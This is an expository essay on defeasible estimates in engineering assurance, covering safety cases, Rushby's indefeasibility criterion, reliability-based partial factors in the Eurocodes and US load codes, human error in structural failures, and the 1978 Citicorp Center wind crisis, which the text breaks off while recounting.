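# Defeasible estimates in engineering safety cases and lessons for AI assurance

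## What a defeasible estimate is, and how a safety case uses one

A defeasible estimate is a judgment or number that is reasonable on present evidence but that new evidence or argument could overturn, even if nobody reasoned badly. Engineers depend on such estimates when they approve a bridge, a reactor or an aircraft, because nobody can prove that it will never fail. In several industries, they defend the approval in a document called a safety case. Researchers and developers working on advanced AI have taken up the practice since 2024, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes.

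*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) introduces the subject with an everyday example, the annual inspection of a car. A BMW passed its British roadworthiness test in April 2025 with no defects noted, and for months afterwards the owner could reasonably assume that the tyres were sound. At the next test, a year and about 5,700 miles later, the inspector found a nail in a front tyre. The car still passed, with advice to watch the tyre and repair it if necessary, but the owner could no longer assume that the tyres were undamaged. The nail is not evidence that the 2025 inspection was careless or that the owner was foolish to rely on it.

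A deductive conclusion, by contrast, holds whatever facts are added, as long as its premises stand. Suppose that three stages of a control system run one after another, that they take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and that nothing else takes any time. The whole then takes at most 9 milliseconds, and anyone who rejects that figure has to reject a premise, perhaps by timing a stage that took 5. Logicians call deduction monotonic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. The car owner, however, may have to give up the conclusion after learning one new fact, even while still accepting every premise (the certificate, the date, the mileage).

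The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that even when an agreement meets the standard definition of a contract, some further circumstance can defeat the claim that a contract exists. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock later sorted such considerations, which he called defeaters, into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. For example, if an ornithologist says that not all swans are white, and someone everyone trusts says the ornithologist is incompetent, the ornithologist may happen to be right, but his word no longer supports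 the claim.

In the car example, the nail is a rebutting defeater. News that the garage had been signing certificates without inspecting the cars would be an undercutting defeater, though the tyres might still be perfect. Some later writers separate out a third kind, the undermining defeater, for doubts about the evidence itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies all three to AI.

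A defeater can itself be defeated. If Herbert's report was the only reason to doubt that all swans are white, Simon's remark restores the original conclusion. When two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, one reporting rain and the other no rain, Pollock advises believing neither until there is more evidence.

Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument*, had already included exceptions in his scheme for arguments. Take the claim that Harry is a British subject. The data are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant linking the data to the claim is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how strongly the warrant supports the claim. Conditions of rebuttal are circumstances in which the rule would not apply. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* repeats Toulmin's examples: Harry's parents might be aliens,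 or he might have become a naturalised American. Under this scheme, a bare figure such as "one failure in 10,000 demands" is incomplete because it states a claim without data, a warrant, a qualifier or conditions of rebuttal.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting is part of the claim. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, give the example of an AI system that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The system may be acceptably safe in one hospital with trained staff, but moving it to another hospital or letting untrained staff use it may defeat the claim, even though the software is the same.

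Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the 1965 Act, nuclear plants need a licence, and the standard licence conditions, enforced by the nuclear regulator, ONR, require an adequate safety case and periodic review and reassessment. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), the practice spread to the chemical industry after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster followed at Seveso in Italy two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers had to write their own reports on what could go wrong at hazardous sites. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases for the offshore oil industry.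 The nuclear precedent is more than twenty years older than Cullen's report, although Stroud dates the concept from that report.

The new regimes made the operator responsible for reasoning about safety. Older regulations often specified what a factory had to do, down to when someone had to inspect a power press. Under a safety case regime, the operator, who knows the plant best, has to find the hazards and show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can prohibit the operation. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts it, running the plant in any way other than the case describes is an offence.

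Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit of a safety case comes from writing it. While preparing a case for an oil platform built in the 1970s, one operator realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Wilkinson also acknowledges that it is not uncommon for inspectors to find a plant that is better or worse than its safety case describes.

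Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. Two notations are common, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has written at length on how to judge such trees, and Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives a deliberately trivial one for a piece of software. In words, it looks like this:

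- Claim: the software is correct.
  - Subclaim: the testing is adequate.
    - Evidence: the test results.
    - Evidence: a description of how the engineers chose the tests and how much of the software the tests cover.
  - Evidence: version records showing that the software in service is the software that the engineers tested.

The arguments connect the levels. Somebody has to explain, at the lower level, why these results, from tests chosen in this way, make the testing adequate and, at the upper level, why adequate testing of the right version is enough to show correctness, which is much harder. CAE requires a written justification for each argument, much like Toulmin's warrant. The corresponding box in GSN describes how the argument proceeds, and Rushby observes that engineers often leave it out.

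Critics can also use the tree to identify which part of the argument an objection affects. A wrong output in service rebuts the top claim. If the method for judging whether tests passed turns out to be faulty, the test results no longer support the subclaim, whether or not the software is correct.

### Failure probability and confidence

A system's failure rate is separate from anyone's confidence in the argument about that rate. An engineer who claims that a valve sticks no more than once in 1,000 demands may be 60% or 99% sure of the claim, but the valve's actual failure rate is the same either way.

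This relies on a distinction between chance variation in the world (aleatory uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Whether the next demand on a program hits a fault is partly a matter of chance, but the program either contains a fault or doesn't, and the engineers don't know which. More review and testing can reduce that ignorance without changing the program or the demands it will meet.

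Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, combines the two quantities in a formula for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a protection system fails when something calls on it to act:

pfd = P(fails, if faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free))

P(fault-free) is a degree of confidence that the safety case must justify. In Rushby's reading, early nuclear regulators gave the safety argument no credit, in effect setting P(fault-free) to 0, and required enough random testing to show that the system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no faults, testing to one failure in 100 demands would have given the same result (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001) at much lower cost. The whole saving depends on a judgment that one overlooked defeater could overturn. Rushby warns that the formula is simplified, since a full treatment must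 distinguish chance from ignorance and justify handling the two factors separately.

Airliners put more strain on the formula. American guidance mentions a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for catastrophic failures, as an aid to engineering judgment. If every fault were certain to cause a failure, certifiers would have to be 99.9999999% sure that there were no faults, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". He goes back to the rule that the number was meant to explain, that nobody should expect such a failure in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That might mean 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. The probability of getting through n flights is

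P(survive n) = P(fault-free) + (1 − P(fault-free)) × (1 − P(fails, if faulty))ⁿ

and the first term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose 90% confidence in the absence of faults, and a one-in-a-million chance per flight that a faulty system fails. Over 100 million flights the second term all but vanishes and 0.9 remains. Nearly everything that anyone can say about the lifetime of the fleet is then confidence in an argument.

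A 90% figure still means that about one in ten aircraft types approved this way would have faults, so experience in service has to provide some of the evidence. A new type enters service with few aircraft. Six months without failure support a prediction about the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. The authorities can step in if a fault appears, as they did in January 2013 when they grounded the Boeing 787 over its batteries. Rushby offers this as a retrospective explanation of why certification has worked; certifiers don't do this calculation. He also concedes that putting numbers on confidence rests on "very subjective grounds". The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, the approval of an aircraft type is an estimate that the authorities keep testing for as long as the type flies.

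### Rushby's demand for indefeasible arguments

Because so much depends on the argument, Rushby wants it to be "indefeasible", a term he takes from the theory of knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice reads two o'clock from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet it seems wrong to say she knows the time. One solution is to count a justified true belief as knowledge only if it has no defeater, which is a fact that would remove the justification if the believer learned it.

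That is too strict, because misleading facts can be defeaters too. Suppose people see Tom steal a library book, but his mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement is a defeater, but it is itself defeated because she has dementia and there is no twin. The requirement is therefore that every defeater be defeated. Only someone omniscient could check this, so Rushby requires only that the people judging the case "cannot imagine any" new information that would make them withdraw it. Assurance 2.0, a method he developed with Robin Bloomfield, keeps the same ideal.

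The criterion sets different standards for evidence and reasoning in a tree of claims. Evidence only has to be strong enough to pass a threshold, because testing is always partial and engineers can do more of it if they need to. But they must eliminate any doubt that would make the evidence worthless, such as whether they tested the wrong version. The steps from subclaims to claims must be deductive, so that no defeater can make a claim false when its subclaims are true.

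Critics reply that nobody can foresee every "unknown unknown". Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, reproduces a small safety case that illustrates the problem. The claim that a control system is acceptably safe rests partly on engineers having dealt with three hazards. Formal verification (a mathematical check of the design) eliminates one, and fault tree analysis puts the probabilities of the other two below one in a million and one in a thousand per year. The conclusion also depends on the premise that there is no fourth hazard. Rushby would write this premise into the case and support it with evidence about the method used to search for hazards, its past record, and the diligence of the people who used it. He insists that this "is not a trick", and it does allow reviewers to weigh the doubt explicitly. But doubt remains, because evidence of a thorough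 search is itself defeasible, and Rushby grants that "in the abstract" nobody can be sure of having found every necessary assumption.

The Boeing 737 Max is an awkward example here because, as far as Rushby knew in 2020, the flight-control software involved in its crashes met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Even a flawless argument that the software was correct would not have prevented the crashes. Rushby answers that a separate process should have examined the requirements, and that Boeing apparently failed to apply it with any diligence.

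Kaas and Habli, by contrast, hold that a safety claim can be knowledge, but fallible knowledge, because it rests on informal argument and defeasible evidence, and they think it vital that people keep scrutinising it. Their position is closer to Rushby's than it first appears, because Rushby wrote in 2013 that an assurance argument, unlike a proof, is open to revision when objections or new information arrive. His criterion is best read as a standard the case must meet when somebody signs it, even if the signature has to be withdrawn later. Many other writers accept gaps in the reasoning at the time of signing as unavoidable, but Rushby does not. He is less sure about applying the criterion to systems built on machine learning, whose workings are opaque and whose surroundings may be unpredictable. In the slides *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* he leans towards keeping it even there, because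 it obliges engineers to try to think of everything.

However, what people can imagine depends on who they are. Rushby's 2013 paper cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined, and the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they caught. So for any defeasible estimate, it is worth asking how its makers stated it, who could challenge it, and what led them to revise it. An outsider can hardly look for defeaters without seeing both the evidence for the estimate and the conditions under which it holds. Someone who finds a defeater needs the standing to be heard, which British law gives to the regulator. Writing a safety case can itself prompt revision, as it did for the operator that discovered its missing shutdown valves this way, but the offshore industry had to write safety cases only after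 an inquiry into 167 deaths.

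## Structural design codes: safety margins tied to a failure probability

An engineer designing an ordinary office block follows a design code instead of writing a safety case. The committee that wrote the code has already decided how much stronger than its load each part of such a building must be. Its judgment about what margin is enough is a defeasible estimate that governs a huge number of structures, and most of the people who rely on it never see a failure probability.

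Until the 1960s, code writers stated the margin as a single factor of safety. An engineer calculated the stress in a beam under its expected load and kept it below, say, 60% of the stress at which the steel would yield, a factor of 5/3. That factor was a value judgment based on experience, and Bruce Ellingwood, who led the later American reform, recalls in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that no one knew the risk of failure for such a structure.

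A single safety factor can also mislead. Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and C. Allin Cornell give an example in the National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980). At one edge of a structure's base, its own weight presses down with 400 pounds per square inch while the wind pulls up with 500. The resulting tension of 100 is half of what the material can bear, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the tension doubles to 200, which is the material's limit. Investigators have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

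### Strength, load and the reliability index

In limit-state design, engineers first list the ways a structure could stop doing its job, called limit states. Collapse and overturning are ultimate limit states. Sagging floors and uncomfortable vibration are serviceability limit states, and code writers tolerate a higher chance of them because they rarely kill anyone. For each ultimate limit state, engineers compare a strength R with the load S acting against it, and the structure fails when R is less than S.

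Nobody knows either quantity exactly. Steel varies from batch to batch, and the heaviest snowfall of the next 50 years hasn't happened yet. Engineers therefore describe each quantity by a mean and a standard deviation (σ), which measures its spread. If R and S are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the margin R − S follows one too, and the reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

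β = (mean R − mean S) / √(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose a beam has a mean strength of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and its load has a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The average margin is 100 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25, so the reliability index β is 100/25 = 4.0 and the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. If the standard deviation of the load rises to 25 and nothing else changes, β drops to about 3.1 and the failure probability rises to about 9 in 10,000, nearly 30 times as high. The traditional factor of safety stays the same, because average strength is still twice average load.

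The extra spread could come from greater variation in the load or only from poorer measurement. The formula treats both the same way, so better measurements can raise β even if the beam hasn't changed. When a problem has too many variables or too complicated a shape for the formula, engineers can use simulation, including methods for rare failures that researchers have since applied to neural networks.

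### From a target β to partial factors

EN 1990 is the head document of the Eurocodes, the European family of structural design codes. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British printing of the first edition, recommends a minimum β for ultimate limit states that depends on how bad a failure would be. The last column below shows each β converted with the formula above.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Implied failures per million |
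|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm stores | 3.3 | 480 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 72 |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 |

For homes and offices, the document also gives a target β of 4.7 over one year. This is nearly the same requirement, because a structure with a β of 4.7 in each of 50 independent years has a β of about 3.8 over all 50.

An annex to EN 1990 shows how a code committee can turn the target β into two fixed values, a high design load and a low design strength. Designers then only have to check that the design strength exceeds the design load, and don't calculate β for each beam. The chance that the real load exceeds the design load should be Φ(−0.7β), and the chance that the real strength falls below the design strength should be Φ(−0.8β). For a β of 3.8, these chances are about 0.4% and 0.1%.

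In the first version of the worked example, the design load is 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 15 = 139.9 and the design strength is 200 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 20 = 139.2. The beam narrowly fails the check, even though its β of 4.0 is above the target. The multipliers 0.7 and 0.8 are approximations meant for many different beams. They are conservative for this one, because the exact multiplier for its load would be 0.6.

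A partial factor is the design value of a load divided by its characteristic value, the reference figure the designer looks up or calculates. If the characteristic load in the example were the mean of 100, the partial factor would be about 1.4. For variable loads such as snow, code writers instead choose a characteristic value that the load seldom exceeds.

The Eurocode's usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, mainly the structure's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads such as people, snow and wind. Suppose the weight of a floor puts 60 units of load on a beam and the people on it add another 40. The designer checks that the beam can carry 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40 = 141 units, after reducing the beam's strength by a further factor.

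According to a note in the BSI text, the leading principle for most of the factors was "calibration to a long experience of building tradition". The committee mostly used probability theory to check numbers that engineers already trusted, rather than to derive 1.35 and 1.5 from 3.8.

The 2023 revision kept the factors of 1.35 and 1.5. Paolo Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, explains the decision in *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (2025), his slides for a European workshop. The committee drew on *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), in which Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues found that designs using these factors meet the 3.8 target on average "with sufficient accuracy". When they optimised the factors mathematically, however, they got 1.2 for permanent loads, 1.6 for occupancy, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. If the 40 units in the floor example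 were snow on a roof, a designer using the optimised factors would have to allow for 166 units instead of 141.

They advised against such a jump because the theoretical basis was open to question, the track record showed no urgent need and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. This is a reasonable way to handle a defeasible estimate, since a calculation that rests on assumed distributions is a weak rebutting defeater against decades in which most roofs have stayed up. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports that average reliability generally exceeds the target, but with a large scatter and a non-negligible percentage of design situations below it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared the values that 20 countries had chosen for their own versions of the Eurocodes and also found some cases below the target.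 *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that targets and factors are still under discussion.

The revision did add a class of consequences above the old three and another below them, and a separate Part 2 will deal with existing structures. It also made robustness an explicit requirement, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Rushby addressed unknown hazards by arguing that the list of hazards is complete. Robustness offers some protection if it is not, though the new text assumes that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are robust enough without extra measures. According to BSI's *Eurocode basis of structural and geotechnical design*, the first-generation documents remain the applicable standards in Britain until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or a project specifies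 otherwise.

### The American calibration

American engineers did something similar more openly. In the late 1970s, separate groups wrote the specifications for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and each might have adopted its own probability-based loads, which would have caused trouble in any building that mixed materials. So Ellingwood brought Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards in the summer of 1979 to develop a single set of load factors.

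The code's developers worked backwards from existing practice. They designed common parts such as beams, columns, walls and welds to the rules then in force, and calculated the reliability index β for each from the available statistics on loads and materials. The values varied by material and type of part, and even more by type of load. β was typically 3.0 for weight combined with occupancy or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. The developers then looked for load factors that would reproduce those levels more evenly. For weight and occupancy, they arrived at 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load.

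The method assumes that the buildings of 1979 were safe enough. The evidence for this was the profession's long record, in which collapses were rare. Ellingwood says that learning from experience works well while technology is stable or changes slowly, so a new material or an unfamiliar kind of structure would undercut the inference. The four engineers also limited the claim to buildings and similar structures, warning that their data did not cover, for example, traffic on bridges or pressure surges in reactor containments.

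The calibration showed that existing safety levels differed between types of load. Under the formula, the three values of β correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740 for weight combined with occupancy or snow, 1 in 160 for wind and 1 in 25 for earthquakes. Nobody had chosen these differences, which were hidden in the old safety factors. The National Bureau of Standards report lists several possible responses. Engineers might show that the simplified wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, or that the margins for gravity loads were needlessly high. They might also find a reason to accept lower safety against wind and earthquakes, or agree to raise those loads. The four thought that the whole profession should debate the question, and kept the existing levels in the meantime.

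The standard's committee included researchers, building-code officials, and industry and trade associations. Its procedure required public review and a ballot, which gave other people a formal chance to object. The load factors entered the American standard in 1982 and, according to NIST, remained essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition. Engineers in several other countries adopted similar load combinations.

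### Notional probabilities and human error

A note in EN 1990 describes the failure probability and β as "only notional values" that may not match actual failure rates. Engineers use these notional values to calibrate codes and compare structures.

One reason is that the calculated failure probability depends on the tails of the distributions, where there are few data. The code writers often have to assume a shape, and the BSI text states that it uses normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity" when others would have been more appropriate. In the second version of the worked example, with the more variable load, the failure probability was about 9 in 10,000. If strength and load instead follow lognormal distributions (skewed, with a longer upper tail) with the same means and standard deviations, it is about 34 in 10,000.

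Human error is a bigger reason. Partial factors cover ordinary variation in loads, materials and dimensions, and some error in the engineers' models. They don't cover a designer who forgets a load case or a builder who leaves out the reinforcement. The 2023 text states this in its main rules, with a note that it "does not make allowance for gross human errors".

A 2003 collapse in Maastricht shows the kind of error that a calculated failure probability leaves out. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) describes how the column supporting a stack of balconies was moved towards the edge of the slabs for appearance, which left it standing on a small concrete ridge. The lowest slab was then made thinner to save money. Workers noticed cracks and added a steel support, but nobody investigated further. A few months after the building was finished, the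 ridge gave way and five balconies fell, killing two people. A court fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not checking the detail properly and not investigating after the cracks appeared.

Terwel and his co-authors combined three Dutch collections of failures (401 cases from a construction newspaper, 189 from a confidential reporting scheme and 151 from arbitration awards) and attribute about 90% of the 741 cases to human error. They also describe the best-known earlier survey, in which Schneider and Matousek examined 800 failures from insurers' files and concluded in 1976 that effective checking could have prevented many of them. Love (2011) cites that survey for the claim that gross errors cause 80 to 90% of structural failures.

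Studies of single materials also attribute failures mainly to human error. For timber, Frühwald (2011), in *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, traced about half of 127 failures to the designer, about a quarter to people on the building site, and only about 11% to wood quality or production. *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018) covers 230 cases and links the majority to planning errors. Heavy snow sometimes triggered a failure but was not its underlying cause. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) draws on more than 400 collapses and other incidents and finds gross error more often than the normal variation that design rules consider.

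These surveys all start from failures or reported mistakes, so they can estimate how many failures involved an error but not how often an error leads to failure. In the newspaper collection, the type of error was unknown in 128 of the 401 cases. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) reviewed 216 publications in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, and complain that investigators in construction usually stop once they have found a "human error", without asking which deadlines, budgets or working conditions made it likely. They think this habit helps to explain why so many studies attribute 60% to 90% of failures to human error. Even the lowest of these figures would leave most failures outside the probability calculation.

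Rare blunders can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one beam in 1,000 contains an error that halves its mean strength from 200 to 100. Under the first load in the worked example, which has a mean of 100, a faulty beam would have an even chance of failing. Faulty beams would then add about 500 failures per million to the 32 that the formula gives, so a β of 4.0 would be a poor guide to how often such beams fail.

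Larger partial factors would help somewhat by leaving more strength to absorb a mistake, but they can't make mistakes rarer. EN 1990 relies on checking to do that. In the 2002 edition, designers of low-consequence structures check their own work. For homes and offices, a different person should check it, and for grandstands and concert halls, a different organisation should. This gives somebody the job of looking for defeaters in each design, which no committee can do in advance. Terwel and his co-authors judge that such quality assurance is too often faulty in practice.

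Critics can therefore fairly object that a figure like 72 in a million isn't a frequency and lends false precision to a judgment. The usual reply is that β makes designs comparable. The American report uses the term "relative reliability" throughout, and *Load and resistance factor design*, a paper on the method for steel buildings, also treats β as a comparative measure. This is a strong reply, because without β no one could have said that safety margins differed between beams of different materials, or between gravity and earthquake loads. A comparison can survive errors in the absolute numbers if they affect both designs about equally. It's less trustworthy when one design is novel or hard to build, because people may make more mistakes with it, and β doesn't account for those mistakes.

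The reply also doesn't justify quoting the number to the public as the risk of collapse. The low Dutch death rate doesn't confirm the calculated probabilities either. The newspaper collection contains only three deaths from structural failures in 17 years, or about 1 per 100 million residents per year, far below the limit of 1 in 100,000 that underlies the Dutch rules for existing buildings. Terwel and his co-authors explain this partly by hidden strength, since real structures can redistribute loads and often have better materials than the calculation assumes. Warnings also help, because at least 168 of the newspaper cases showed physical signs before the full damage occurred, and people sometimes had time to get out. The calculation therefore omits both the main cause of failure and much of what protects people from it, and in the Netherlands these omissions have roughly offset each other.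 The period also happened to include no rare catastrophe with many deaths.

### Reassessing a finished structure

Once a building stands, engineers can learn about that particular building rather than buildings in general. The background report by Vrouwenvelder and colleagues lists inspections, monitoring and proof loads among the observations engineers can use to update the building's estimated failure probability. The owner may then have to inspect the building further, repair it or demolish it.

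The report also discusses lower targets for existing structures. One argument for these is that adding steel at the design stage is much cheaper than adding it to an occupied building. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* already bases the target on both the relative cost of safety measures and the consequences of failure.

A proof load is a deliberate test load, usually heavier than the structure normally carries. If the structure survives a proof load p, then its strength must have been greater than p. Engineers cut off the part of the strength distribution below p and rescale what remains:

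P(failure, given survival of p) = P(R < S and R > p) / P(R > p)

If the beam with a mean strength of 200 and the less variable load survives a proof load of 150, its estimated failure probability falls from 32 in a million to about 2.5 in a million, and β rises from 4.0 to about 4.6. The test has only about a 0.6% chance of breaking the beam, but beams weaker than 150 account for more than nine-tenths of the failure probability, and survival rules them out. Surviving a load of only 100 would barely change the estimate, because almost no beam of this kind is that weak. For the same reason, years of ordinary use are weaker evidence of strength than owners tend to think.

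The test is even more effective against human error, because it loads the beam as built. In the hypothetical case where one beam in 1,000 has half its proper strength, the failure probability before the test is about 530 in a million. Very few of the faulty beams could carry 150, so a successful test again lowers the estimate to about 2.5 in a million.

All of this assumes that the test acts on the structure in the same way as the real load, does not damage it, and is not followed by any loss of strength. Corrosion after the test would be an undercutting defeater. Engineers also cannot apply some loads on request, such as a severe storm against a skyscraper. When doubts arose in 1978 about Citicorp Center, a finished tower in New York, engineers had to revisit the wind calculation.

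## Citicorp Center, 1978: a finished tower's wind calculation is reopened

Citicorp Center opened in midtown Manhattan in 1977 as the seventh-tallest building in the world. The following summer its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a storm New York could expect every 16 years might bring it down. Welders strengthened the tower at night while people went on working in it by day. The public learned the reason only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern's *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* appeared in the New Yorker. Researchers have since questioned whether the wind that alarmed LeMessurier was the real danger.

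### The tower and its braces

A church owned one corner of the site and sold it on condition that the bank build a new church there, with none of the tower's columns passing through it. LeMessurier therefore stood the 59-storey tower on a central core and four columns 114 feet high, one at the middle of each side, so the corners overhang by 72 feet. Behind the façade, 48 diagonal steel braces, arranged in giant V shapes called chevrons, carry loads to the columns.

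The frame was unusually light, with 25,000 tons of steel compared with 60,000 in the Empire State Building. To reduce swaying, LeMessurier put a tuned mass damper at the top, a 400-ton concrete block on springs and a film of oil. The damper was meant to keep the tenants comfortable and was not designed as a safety device.

New York's building code required a check only for wind hitting a face of the building at right angles. This is usually enough because, as the forensic engineer Sean Brady explains in *Citicorp Center tower*, a building that can resist winds on its faces can typically resist winds on its corners, known as quartering winds. The case for the tower's safety consisted of a calculation for face winds and an assumption (the warrant, in Toulmin's scheme) that no other direction was worse.

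Accounts differ on whether anyone had examined that assumption. LeMessurier said he hadn't looked at quartering winds during the design. But in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, the architecture professor Eugene Kremer reports that two senior colleagues of LeMessurier told him the firm had considered them. One of the two, Robert McNamara, recalled that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early on and decided they did not govern the design, meaning they did not produce the largest forces. Kremer adds that until late 1968 New York had required frames to resist wind "from any direction".

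The braces were too long to ship in one piece, so LeMessurier's drawings specified welded joints between the sections. Bethlehem Steel, which built the frame, offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit for using bolts instead, and LeMessurier's New York office accepted in August 1974. LeMessurier said he found out only in May 1978, while discussing two towers in Pittsburgh. McNamara says he put the proposal to LeMessurier when Bethlehem made it. The bolts were weaker than welds but adequate for the forces the engineers had specified, so the change alone was no reason to doubt the tower. But it removed spare strength that could have compensated for an error in those forces.

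### Two students and a recalculation

Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, was writing her thesis on the tower in 1978. Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in LeMessurier's New York office, sent her drawings and calculations. She calculated that quartering winds produced much higher stresses than face winds, and asked for the firm's own figures. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier* recounts that Weinstein promised to send them but never did, and that he assured her the building was safe. Hartley deferred to him and included both her numbers and his reassurance in the thesis. Her supervisor queried the inconsistency.

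Her result was an undercutting defeater. It cast doubt on the assumption that face winds were the worst case, without showing that any part of the tower would break. Unlike most outsiders, she had seen the evidence, but as an undergraduate she had little standing to challenge a famous firm.

Lee DeCarolis, a first-year architecture student in New Jersey, telephoned LeMessurier directly. DeCarolis's professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. DeCarolis says he knew nothing about quartering winds or bolts, so he offered no defeater, but the call set LeMessurier thinking about a lecture for his own students, and he decided to calculate the effect of wind at 45 degrees. It is unclear how much LeMessurier had heard of Hartley's query, which he never clarified before his death in 2007, according to *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro, 2016), a case study for architects.

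According to Morgenstern, LeMessurier found that a quartering wind, which strikes the building at a corner, raised the force in half the braces by 40%. Each brace carries force from wind on either of two adjacent faces, and in a quartering wind the two effects add in half the braces and cancel in the rest. Such a wind can be split into two equal components at right angles, each about 71% of the whole. Together they come to 141%, which is probably the origin of the 40%. Vardaro, citing a lecture LeMessurier gave at MIT, also reports that the stresses nearly doubled, which would follow if each component were as strong as a full face wind.

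The effect on the joints was much larger. As in the Ellingwood group's example of wind lifting the edge of a structure, the bolts hold only the difference between the wind's pull and the weight pressing the joint together. If the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight presses with 75, the bolts must hold 25. A quartering wind raises the pull to 140 while the weight still presses with 75, so the bolts must hold 65. This is an increase of 160%, the figure Morgenstern gives.

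In New York on 24 July, LeMessurier discovered that his team had sized the bolts for face winds only. The team had also mistakenly classed the braces as trusses instead of columns. The weight on a joint counteracts the wind's pull, and for columns the American steel specification allowed engineers to subtract only three-quarters of that weight from the wind force, which left a margin of safety. This rule did not apply to trusses, so the team had subtracted all of the weight. Vardaro illustrates the difference with a joint that the wind pulls with a force of 2,000 and the weight presses with 1,600. Subtracting the full weight leaves 400, which takes four bolts. Under the column rule, 800 remains, which takes eight.

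So the joints had about half the bolts LeMessurier thought they needed, even for face winds. This was another undercutting defeater, because the calculation no longer showed that the joints were adequate.

Two days later LeMessurier flew to Canada to see Alan Davenport, whose laboratory had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. Davenport warned that vibration could push the increase in stress in the braces above 40%. LeMessurier then went through the wind-tunnel forces joint by joint at his summer house in Maine. The weakest joint was on the 30th floor, and he concluded that if it failed the whole tower would collapse. From weather records he estimated that a storm strong enough to break it had a one-in-16 chance of occurring in any year. With the damper running, the chance was one in 55, but the damper needed electricity, which a storm could cut off.

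This estimate was a rebutting defeater. If the years are independent, an annual chance of one in 16 amounts to about 96% over 50 years, and one in 55 to about 60%. Later retellings have blurred the claim. *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (Marani, 2025), a review of Michael Greenburg's book on the episode, describes a one-in-16 chance of failure if diagonal winds exceed 70 miles per hour and the damper has no power. That conditional chance would be far less alarming than a one-in-16 chance each year of a storm that destroys the building.

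### The repair

LeMessurier informed the architect's lawyer on 31 July, his insurers' lawyers the next day and Citicorp the day after that. The lawyers called in Leslie Robertson, an engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. LeMessurier thought emergency generators would make the damper dependable enough for people to stay in the building. Robertson refused to count the damper, on which the 55-year figure depended, because nobody had proved its value as a safety device. Citicorp still got the generators, along with round-the-clock technicians from the damper's manufacturer.

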